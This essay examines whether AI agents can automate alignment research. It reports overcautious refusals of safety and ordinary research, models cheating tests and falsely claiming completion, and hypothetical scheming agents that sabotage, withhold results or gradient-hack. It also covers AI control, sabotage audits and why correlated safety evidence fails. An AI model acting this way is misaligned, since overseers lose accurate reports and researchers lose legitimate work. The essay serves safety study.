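Safety researchers can start earlier still if methods developed on small models also work on large ones. Capabilities researchers already rely on this to save compute, and *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* expects safety researchers to do the same. In its example, an experiment needs a million runs of a large model, while the agent designing it needs only a thousand. Suppose the agent spends ten times as long finding an equally informative experiment on a model that uses a hundredth of the compute. The total compute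 then falls from 1,001,000 runs of the large model to the equivalent of 20,000, a fiftyfold saving. The essay acknowledges that small experiments won't always be as informative.

So far, the evidence on transfer is mixed. Chen and colleagues' methods also worked on larger models, but a weak-to-strong method that agents developed on small models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Some failures may not occur in small models, in which case researchers could not use those models to practise fixing them.

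### Do capabilities researchers have to wait too?

Capabilities researchers also have to train a large model before they can be sure what it can do. Carlsmith points out that difficulty judging an agent's research can also slow the automation of capabilities work. If both fields have to wait for each new model, it is less obvious that safety research will fall further behind.

A new generation of models arrives only when capabilities researchers have done enough work to build it, so they can't fall behind it the way safety researchers can. A developer has to decide to wait for safety researchers, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its long-running model. The lag therefore depends on company policy as well as on how fast agents work. Carlsmith thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if agents could do alignment research as well as the best people.

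*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a reason not to count on future AI systems to help safety research catch up. It predicts that alignment will require many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and that companies will keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including capabilities research, while those experiments run.

### Failures that take days to appear

Sonnet 5 averaged a little over an hour per attempt. It could not have worked at that speed on a failure that appears only after a model has spent days on a task. If each attempt needed a two-day test, and the agent had to learn from each result before trying again, 50 attempts would take at least 100 days. More chips would let the agent run many tests at once but would not shorten any of them.

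OpenAI warns that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which tests designed for shorter tasks may miss. Chen and colleagues expect that researchers will need many long runs to observe some harder failures reliably. They warn that alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get, but they don't expect alignment progress to stop.

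This is a prediction, and the experiments didn't measure how fast the two fields were moving. Longer tasks may also slow capabilities tests more than, say, honesty tests.

Rare failures are a stronger reason to expect slower progress in alignment. Suppose a model succeeds at about half of a set of tasks that each take two days. A hundred runs are enough to measure its success rate to within about ten percentage points. If the model sabotages one task in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. That is 6,000 days of running time, or more than 16 years. They could do the runs in parallel, but that would be expensive, and they would need many more runs to tell whether a fix had halved the rate.

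Progress can stall even when feedback is fast. In one of Chen and colleagues' week-long experiments, on a model with 72 billion parameters, the agents found their best solution about halfway through. They made another 112 attempts over the remaining 80 hours without improving on it.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict whether a fix will work, so that agents can reserve long experiments for the most promising ideas. They also want agents to get better at stopping unpromising experiments early and choosing quick measurements that predict slow results. These tools might save a lot of time on failures similar to ones researchers have already studied. Researchers would still have to run some of the long experiments to find out whether the forecasts also hold for a new kind of failure.

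## Why are errors in automated alignment research hard to catch?

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that automated research could produce badly wrong conclusions from experiments on a new model, even if none of the agents is scheming, and that the people reviewing the work might not notice.

### Each generation assesses the next

In one plan, agents gradually take over alignment research. A laboratory starts with an agent, Agent 0, that isn't scheming. Agent 0 helps people study its successor, Agent 1, and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each agent is capable enough to do the research the next one requires.

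A useful assessment has to show that the risk is low and be calibrated. If a laboratory gives many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be schemers. The assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge Agent 1's research, since the next assessment will depend on that research. A mistake at one stage can therefore make all the later assessments wrong. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a schemer, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

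If nobody finds a way to align the next agent, researchers at least know it and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a case where the research looks convincing but the assessment is wrong, so the laboratory confidently deploys a misaligned agent.

Errors could be hard to catch because the assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, someone has to judge how much a result on a model organism reveals about Agent 1. If people tend to overrate such results, an agent trained on their feedback will learn to overrate them too, and reviewers with the same bias will approve its work.

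In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026) argues that alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this, because feedback is often either direct or safe, but not both. For example, giving a drug to patients tests it more directly than trying it in a petri dish, but the patients may die if it fails.

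Capabilities researchers can run tests between these extremes. To train an agent to make money, a company could give it a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a business to run. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher financial and legal risk, but a company could survive several failures. Alignment researchers may not be able to work up to their most direct test, giving a system real power, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Griffin claims only that capabilities researchers can usually survive testing whether they have succeeded, not that making AI more capable is safe.

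How much this matters depends on how similar successive models are. If each is only slightly more capable than the last, the results of safe experiments on one should mostly apply to the next. A commenter on Griffin's post is fairly optimistic because AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous. Griffin thinks it is an open question whether lessons from current models will carry over to superhuman ones.

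### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

People make mistakes in alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that agents' mistakes will be harder to find.

One reason errors are hard to catch is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts could teach the agent to avoid those 80 but not the other 20. The agent would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would catch none of the remaining ones and might conclude that its work was flawless.

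Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This is easy to fix once somebody notices it. Models can also recognise authorship from subtle clues, so wording that looks ordinary to a person might still reveal to a model that it is being tested.

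Mistakes are also more likely to recur across the whole body of research. Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so a hundred of them may all miss the same flaw, whereas a hundred people with different backgrounds probably wouldn't. The amount of research makes this worse because an assessment might draw on thousands of papers, with connections between them that nobody has spotted, and reviewers would be under pressure to read quickly.

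Finally, some arguments about superhuman systems may be too difficult for people to follow, however much time reviewers have. They might use concepts that people don't have, or rely on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read.

The evidence for these five reasons is uneven. Agents do produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Researchers could still understand the weak-to-strong methods that Anthropic's agents invented, so the claim that agents will produce arguments humans can't understand is a prediction about more capable agents.

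Errors could spread further once agents also choose how to measure success. People invented the score that those agents tried to raise, which is called performance gap recovered. If an agent invents a score with a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect every later study that optimises that score.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that Agent 1 is scheming. They then receive ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if Agent 1 isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds that Agent 1 isn't scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is.

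But the papers may all depend on the same assumption. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the shared assumption is the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour as that of a character it learned during training. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would pass all ten experiments as easily as a safe one.

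To keep the calculation simple, assume that a safe model always passes. A scheming model passes each experiment half the time if the theory is right, and every time if it is wrong. Its chance of passing all ten is

$$0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}+0.1\times 1\approx 0.101$$

Since a safe model is certain to pass, the chance that Agent 1 is scheming is

$$\frac{0.101}{1+0.101}\approx 0.09$$

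The risk is about 9%, more than ninety times as high as it seemed when the researchers treated the papers as independent.

The 10% is the researchers' estimate, before seeing the results, of the chance that the theory is wrong. Ten passes raise that chance to about 18%, because a scheming model is much more likely to pass all ten if the theory is wrong. If 10% were instead their estimate after seeing the results, the remaining risk would be about 5%.

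More papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, since even a hundred would leave it at about 9%. But if the researchers tested the theory itself and reduced the chance that it was wrong to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1%. Agents that can produce papers cheaply may therefore add very little safety unless some of those papers test what the others assume.

Telling which papers depend on each other is often harder than this, because comparing them two at a time can miss the dependence. Suppose three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, whereas independent papers would all be wrong only an eighth of the time.

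The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training to protect its goals (gradient hacking), every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. Banks had a similar problem before 2008, when they priced mortgage-backed securities using correlations from years of rising house prices. When prices fell, loans that had seemed largely unrelated defaulted together.

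Researchers could have an agent pick out a few key papers to combine, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead produce a few new studies designed to capture what the larger collection had found. A separate agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much they had captured. People could then read those few studies carefully. Safety engineers also use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a map can include only the connections somebody has thought of.

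One published reply to the paper is that people will be less overconfident than it suggests. They will know that some AI-generated research is bad, even if they can't tell which, so they will give all of it less weight. The main harm would be lost productivity, because millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds no more than thousands of human ones. If so, alignment research would speed up by much less than the increase in papers, while capabilities researchers could still use any result that improved a benchmark.

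However, giving each paper less weight does not solve the problem of shared assumptions. If the researchers multiplied the odds against scheming by only 1.1 for each paper, ten papers would bring them to a cautious estimate of a 28% chance of scheming. A hundred papers would bring the estimate below 0.01%, which is as overconfident as before. The researchers would also have to limit the total effect of papers that share an assumption.

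### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to judge whether to trust research. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, while process-focused evaluation examines how it was produced. For example, a physicist could evaluate a string theory textbook by checking its claims, while someone who doesn't know string theory could look at its authors' reputations and whether other experts had reviewed it.

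People usually judge a story and the person telling it at the same time. If a suspect gives a detailed and consistent alibi, a detective may believe it partly because most people couldn't invent such a good story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligence, which could easily make one up.

Researchers reviewing a colleague's work can usually assume that the colleague is trying to get the right answer, so they look for honest mistakes. They have less reason to assume this about an AI agent, which may have learned to produce whatever gets a good rating. A review that works well for human research may therefore be too weak for an agent's research, even if the two papers look equally good.

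### Giving reviewers help from AI

Scalable oversight can strengthen output-focused evaluation. Carlsmith lists several ways to do this besides debate. People can divide an evaluation into smaller tasks and have AI systems do some of them. They can also put a great deal of human and AI effort into a few evaluations, then train a model to reproduce the verdicts with less work.

He doubts that these methods can always make up for a lack of expertise. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody divided the work into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. Researchers evaluating automated alignment work would have an easier task, because the work only has to match that of the best human experts.

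Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to dividing the work into smaller tasks. The tasks may still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model organism is to whether Agent 1 is scheming. Most existing methods also assume that a person can answer each small question correctly. Dividing the work still helps if the small questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

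The other objection is that somebody has to combine the answers. This is simple in a debate about a mathematical proof, because the proof is correct if every step is. It is harder in a safety assessment, which combines probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of the ten papers, a reviewer could judge every paper correctly and still estimate the risk at 0.1% instead of 9%.

Some people think these problems are more manageable, because humans will keep checking the most important results for some time and can change an agent's instructions when they notice it repeating a mistake. They also think most of the small judgements that agents make during research don't matter much. This is a good answer to the problem of mistakes that reviewers can recognise, but the paper is mainly about mistakes that reviewers can't recognise.

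Another reply comes from engineering, where teams testing physical machines controlled by AI can list the situations that matter, measure how many they have covered, and check whether the machine behaved acceptably in each. Doing the same for a model would give a clear answer to part of the vague question of whether it is safe. It would not show how to combine correlated evidence, or whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

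### Learning from easier tasks

When people can't judge an agent's work directly, they can test it on similar work that they can judge. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. They train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust its answers at level 3. They could also train an agent to imitate a particular researcher and test whether it still behaves like that researcher on unfamiliar problems. Interpretability could add to this evidence, for instance by ruling out some kinds of deception.

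Bowkis and colleagues apply the same idea to alignment. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn enough about honesty to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. To find out whether it had learned about honesty, people would have to judge its new tests, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place.

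They are also unconvinced by a common argument that agents trained on enough checkable tasks will become good at fuzzy ones too. Models have become good at writing, which is a fuzzy task, but people can tell good writing from bad and so can give useful feedback on it. Their progress at writing is therefore weak evidence of how they will do on tasks where people's feedback is wrong.

Carlsmith is more optimistic. He thinks that studying agents' behaviour could be extremely powerful even without much insight into their internals, provided they aren't scheming. The disagreement is partly about whether success on a series of tasks that people can check is good evidence about the next task, which nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers would need either a detailed understanding of generalisation or a better way to judge the hard task itself, perhaps through scalable oversight.

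Researchers can test some of this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts use AI on problems that experts can mark, much like Carlsmith's proposed string theory experiment. In another proposed experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with the help of agents. This would show which kinds of error get past each kind of review.

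### Agents with a reason to do the work badly

If an agent is scheming, people have to look for deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. The agent could also behave well on every task that people can check and badly on the rest, so its record on the tasks they can check would not be good evidence of how it behaves on the others. Carlsmith therefore thinks evaluation has to meet a higher standard when scheming is possible.

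A scheming agent might hold back on alignment research but not on capabilities research, because good alignment research could expose its hidden objective or help people remove it, while work on faster training code might not threaten it. Success in automating capabilities research would then be a poor guide to how well automated alignment research would go. But the agent might also hold back on capabilities research if it expected a more capable successor to have different goals. Carlsmith also points out that a misaligned AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, so it might do good alignment research and keep the results from people.

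Withheld research is especially hard to detect. Reviewers may recognise a good idea when they see it, but they can't easily tell that an agent had a better one and didn't mention it. They can at least examine sabotaged research, though *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that auditors had difficulty finding the sabotage.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage safety research when they have the chance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5) act as research assistants in simulations of an AI company. Their tasks involved improving, changing or monitoring an AI model, which was sometimes the same model as the assistant.

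The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four. An AI grader flagged some of the transcripts, but people read a sample of those and found only false alarms.

This is encouraging, but Souly and colleagues warn that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. They also tested a limited range of situations. When asked, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 could distinguish the sabotage tests from real use to some extent, so the tests may not show how they would behave in a real laboratory.

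Those two models did frequently refuse to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. They often objected to the research's purpose, such as making models less autonomous. They sometimes refused ordinary AI research too, partly because the model running the test had rewritten harmless tasks to sound worrying. Refusals could slow alignment research, but people can see them and give the work to another model or do it themselves.

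## Are the alignment problems that matter most the hardest to automate?

Agents have made the most progress on alignment problems that come with a score. Whether these are also the problems that matter most depends on what alignment research is for.

Alignment research could aim to reduce the harm current models do, for instance when they flatter users or obey instructions hidden in a web page. It could aim to stop people from losing control of much more capable systems. Or it could try to work out what goals such systems should have, since people might keep perfect control of a system and still give it a goal they come to regret. The table roughly matches each aim with the agendas that serve it best.

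| What matters most | Agendas it favours | How much agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm from present models | Safety training, robustness | Most of the cycle, once people have built good benchmarks |
| Keeping control of much more capable systems | Scalable oversight, AI control, interpretability, model organisms | Many experiments on stand-ins, but people still judge whether the results carry over |
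| Choosing what such systems should aim at | Conceptual theory, research on human values | Arguments and proofs, but nobody can reliably score the conclusions |

The work gets harder to automate further down the table. Someone who worries mainly about present models can therefore be quite optimistic about automation, while someone who thinks the main problem is a superintelligence's goals has much less reason for optimism.

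The aims can also conflict. *Position: ‘AI Alignment’ Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that a realistic intervention can improve alignment in one sense and worsen it in another. Training a model not to write down bad intentions might be an example. Users would see fewer alarming messages, but researchers would lose evidence they need to catch a model working against them.

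People also disagree about how much difficult work is left. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, still fears there won't be enough time to learn from mistakes. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the problems that are difficult to automate may matter little.

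### The case that the central problems resist automation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects that if people handed alignment research to an AI, their own ignorance would be the main obstacle. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with "The Expert", a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this happens by default when people outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. A well-meaning expert might guess what the client needs, and a less scrupulous one might deliver something that only looks right.

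*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* attributes a similar worry to Yudkowsky and Wentworth and sums it up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to make powerful AI safe because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train an agent on their own judgements of alignment research, it will learn to repeat their bad ideas. Grading research is easier than producing it, but this advantage may be small. In 2021, for example, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would become much more capable, and many people who followed the debate couldn't tell who was right. An agent's arguments about alignment might leave them just as confused.

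This argument can't apply to all outsourcing, because people often hire experts successfully. A homeowner who can't wire a house can still see whether the lights come on, and can hire an inspector to look for hidden faults. The worry is strongest where the client can't check the result and inspectors disagree about what counts as a fault.

A comment on Carlsmith's essay goes further and suggests that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. People can ultimately judge capabilities by fairly objective measures, such as revenue from AI or, later, how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but they have to rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. Capabilities researchers can also recover from almost any failure and try again. If the difference is inherent, work on automating alignment cannot remove it, so the commenter concludes that society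 would need laws or norms to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed and that an inherent difference was very possible.

The commenter's argument is about the final test of success, but researchers do most of their work with intermediate tests. An engineer can't use revenue to decide which of two training methods to use next week. Alignment researchers could also work with intermediate tests, but they would need the final test to find out whether those tests were any good.

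### Failures without a benchmark

In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues warned that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. A failure usually gets a benchmark only after somebody has noticed it, described it and found a way to provoke it safely. Researchers have done all three for deception and sycophancy, but not for a takeover attempt by a system far more capable than people. Other failures may not have a name yet because they have never appeared.

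An agent that works through a list of benchmarks will mostly fix problems that people already know about. A laboratory therefore can't judge its progress on unknown failures by how quickly its agents finish the list. Some of the fixes may still prevent failures that nobody has listed, and the failures that remain aren't necessarily worse than the ones fixed.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety and philosophy, thinks that working on the list could even do harm. His *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem is obviously unsolved, but they may well deploy one with an illegible problem, so solving the legible problems may just bring deployment forward. On this view, agents that quickly fix every well-known failure would remove companies' main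 reasons to wait.

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after it misbehaved in new ways, which is some evidence that visible failures make companies wait. But Dai's argument leaves out the value of making present models safer, which is considerable if developers are going to use them as alignment researchers. Building a benchmark can also make an illegible problem legible, because a company leader who can't follow an argument about hidden objectives may still understand that a model failed 40 of 100 tests.

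Dai's worry also applies to automated researchers. In a comment on handing alignment research to AI, Dai distinguishes agents that don't try very hard from agents that try hard but can't solve difficult alignment problems. People can notice a lack of effort even on easy tasks, but they might miss a lack of ability because the agent would produce solutions that look good to them and to itself. Dai suspects that lack of ability could be the more serious danger. Bowkis and colleagues worry about undetected errors in alignment research for similar reasons.

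### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than most capabilities research, but he doesn't think this makes automation hopeless. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a talk he gave at Anthropic in April 2025, he described a "one-two punch" that begins with the easier research. His case has roughly four steps:

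1. Agents take over empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments and formal methods.
2. These agents run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate AI research. They might test forms of scalable oversight, tools for looking inside models, and ways of predicting how an agent trained on one task will behave on another.
3. People use the improved methods to evaluate agents' conceptual research.
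4. Once people can tell whether an agent does good conceptual work, they can safely automate that too.

Agents have already started on the first two steps through their work on weak-to-strong supervision. The third step looks weakest. Suppose agents find a form of debate that raises judges' accuracy on physics questions from 60% to 80%. In physics, debaters can narrow a dispute to a calculation that the judge can check. In a debate about whether future models will have fixed goals, they might narrow it to whether we can infer much about far more capable models from evidence about present ones. The judge would then face the same disagreement that made the original question hard.

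Another commenter on the essay thinks bad philosophical ideas can last indefinitely, while bad scientific ideas are abandoned because their opponents can keep gathering evidence until even stubborn people give in, as happened with plate tectonics. A better method of weighing arguments might help philosophy, but it wouldn't supply that kind of evidence.

It is also hard to find out what an agent has missed. People can usually check an agent's claim that a paper has overlooked an important idea, but if it tells them the paper looks good, they can't easily check that nothing is missing. The commenter who raised this had already seen models politely ignore serious confusions in his or her own work. Carlsmith replied that capabilities researchers have much the same problem, provided the agent isn't deliberately withholding ideas. If they ask an agent for an architecture better than the Transformer,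 they can test its suggestion but can't tell whether it missed a better one.

Eliciting the idea from the agent seems similarly hard in both cases, but the consequences of missing it differ. A company that overlooks a better architecture makes slower progress, while a safety argument that omits one important consideration may be wrong.

Some of what agents learn in the second step should carry over more easily. If experiments produced a reliable way to tell whether an agent was scheming, people could use it whether the agent was studying jailbreaks or moral philosophy. That would deal with agents that deliberately do conceptual work badly, though it would not help much with Dai's honest but incompetent agents.

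Commercial pressure may help with competence, because ordinary science also requires a lot of conceptual thinking. The commenter who worried about missing ideas gives the example of two measurements, of about 1 and 10 milliseconds, of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter. Repeating the experiments would produce the same two numbers, so somebody has to realise that one of them depends on a false assumption and measures something else, such as how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells. Companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good at noticing such errors. Carlsmith agrees, but points out that biologists can test the explanation once they have it, while alignment researchers sometimes can't.

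### How much conceptual work has to come first?

The third step would matter less if people could build a trustworthy automated researcher without solving the conceptual problems first. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can do so without major conceptual advances of the kind that nobody can test by checking predictions. One critic disagrees and calls this an important crux. The critic also worries that the plan sounds easier than it is because people can be vague about which problems they have to solve first and which they can leave to the automated researcher.

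Leike's view is similar to Carlsmith's. He doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, but Transformer reports that he considers it "much easier" to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He also thinks that models are getting more aligned with each iteration, and that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve.

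This would let people leave many conceptual problems until they have better help. They would still have to know that the help was good at conceptual research, so they would face the difficulty in Carlsmith's third step later. By then they might have years of automated experiments to draw on, or they might have very little time.

Agents may also turn out to be unusually good at conceptual work. Dai has considered the possibility that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But he has also warned for years that AI could be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at other subjects, since these fields lack the quick feedback and large amounts of data that AI training needs. He fears that AI could even slow these fields down, by getting better at persuading people of plausible ideas without getting better at finding true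 ones.

One obstacle is that philosophical arguments branch very quickly. If every argument has three serious replies, and each of those has three more, the sixth round alone contains 3⁶ = 729 replies. An AI agent could write them all in an afternoon, but people would still need good judgement to decide which ones to pursue. Dai points out that philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. He thinks many people would be tempted to let the AI decide.

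### Three types of work

In his November 2026 essay, Cotton-Barratt treats alignment work as three separate things to automate. They require different abilities, and a subtly misaligned agent could do different amounts of damage in each.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what they want to achieve. Agents might study how one alignment-relevant variable affects another, or look for training methods that raise a benchmark score. This needs almost the same abilities as automated capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects it to arrive anyway and doesn't see speeding it up as a priority. He thinks the prospect of abundant experimental work makes it more urgent to prepare what those agents will need, especially better specifications of what to measure and try to improve.

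Conceptual research includes choosing those measures and improving people's understanding of what alignment is and how to achieve it. It is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks it would probably be good to speed up its automation if possible, partly because this could also help with broad strategic questions, though he warns that it could contribute to dangerous technologies. He suggests collecting training data, building software that gets better conceptual work out of existing models, and finding ways to learn more from conceptual research that people have already done. Researchers could also build benchmarks of conceptual ability, or just suggest good ones, which AI companies could use to improve their models.

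Direct alignment work means making a particular system as aligned as possible. He compares it to engineering, whereas empirical research is science. An agent might do this work by carefully checking a new model's training data or supervising the model while it trains. Constitutional AI, in which a model's judgements replace human ratings, already automates some of this work.

In the most ambitious version, a model would take part in its own alignment. Ordinary training changes a model in whatever way raises its score. Here, the model would think about each change and accept those that made it more aligned. It wouldn't need perfect values at the start, but it would have to care about being aligned and be honest with itself. Cotton-Barratt likes that this could use the model's full intelligence, but acknowledges that people would find it hard to be confident that its initial motives were good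 enough. If they weren't, it might become more and more committed to the wrong goals.

He suggests designing ways for AI to take a more active part in its own alignment, and producing data that improves its judgement on these tasks. Agents could then study empirically how these methods affect a model, even without a perfect measure of alignment.

Carlsmith wants to automate empirical research first, but he is mainly discussing the order of the work, while Cotton-Barratt is discussing where extra effort would make a difference. Their views on empirical research conflict only if companies build agents that can do empirical alignment research and then use nearly all of them for something else. Carlsmith worries about this, and lists too little compute, staff and money among the ways automated alignment research could fail.

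### Turning hard problems into scored ones

The obvious way to give agents more of the important work is to find ways to score it. This worked for weak-to-strong supervision, where one small model stood in for people and another for a superhuman system. The models differ from what they represent, but researchers can list the differences and design later experiments to reduce them.

A score captures more of an alignment problem when researchers agree on what they are looking for. They broadly agree on what it would mean for a model to have a hidden objective, so they can plant such objectives in models and score agents on finding them. The score is imperfect, but researchers can improve it by planting objectives more realistically.

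Research is harder to automate when people disagree about the goal itself. Suppose researchers want to know how a very capable system should settle moral disputes, and they score each answer by the share of people who approve of it. They have then assumed that the right answer is the popular one, which is part of what they wanted to find out. An agent could also raise the score by making its answers more persuasive. For questions like this, most of the problem is choosing the score, which people have already done by the time an agent starts optimising it.

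### Should people move to the work agents can't do?

Suppose ten researchers have 50 person-years of work that comes with a score and 50 that doesn't. Without agents, they need ten years. Now suppose agents let them do the scored work ten times as fast, so it takes 5 person-years. If five people stay on each kind of work, the unscored half still takes ten years, so the agents save no time overall. If nine people do the unscored work instead, they finish it in about 5.6 years, while the tenth finishes the scored work in five.

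The example assumes that people can switch easily, but a good engineer may be a mediocre philosopher. People who stop running experiments may also become worse at judging the agents' results. It would probably be a mistake for everyone to switch, but researchers whose main job is to adjust training runs and compare scores should expect that job to shrink. In the middle scenario of his forecast, Africa expects researchers to be able to delegate open-ended empirical work by mid-2027, though not a whole research cycle.

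Much of the remaining work falls between running experiments and doing philosophy. People could look for failures that nobody has described, decide how to measure them, and check whether an experiment on a small model still resembles the problem that prompted it. This work suits experienced empirical researchers better than pure theory does, and it gives the agents more to work on.

If nobody could pause AI development, Dai would also want AI to help with strategy. He said that good strategic advice might matter even more than philosophical ability, and that he would ask a competent AI which questions he should be asking it. But he would rather pause now than wait until AI can help more, because by then it may have sped up science and technology much more than philosophy.

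### Evidence that would favour each side

Developers could record the serious failures they find in each new model and note which ones their agents had already worked on. If previously unlisted failures also became rarer, the agents' fixes would seem to reach beyond the benchmarks. If the known failures disappeared but new ones kept appearing just as often, the important problems would look harder to automate.

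Nobody can yet observe whether the lessons of empirical work apply to superhuman systems, a question that *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* leaves open. But researchers could write down what their findings imply about the next generation of models and check those predictions after its release. Accurate predictions over several generations, including some large jumps in ability, would support Carlsmith and Leike, while predictions that became less accurate as the jumps got larger would support Wentworth and Yudkowsky.

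Researchers could test Carlsmith's third step on old disputes that people once had to judge by argument alone and that events later settled, including parts of the 2021 debate about sudden progress. They could give both sides to judges who don't know the outcome, with and without the new evaluation methods. Any AI systems used should have training data that ends before the answer was known. A judge who guessed would have about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right. Even 20 suitable disputes may be hard to find, and the settled ones may be easier to judge than those still open.

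A different experiment could show whether agents were helping experts to think or only persuading them. Two similar groups of experts would discuss the same open question with equally capable agents, but each group's agent would argue for a different answer. If each group came to agree with its own agent, Dai's fear would look justified. If both groups moved towards the same answer, people would have better reason to trust agents with conceptual work.
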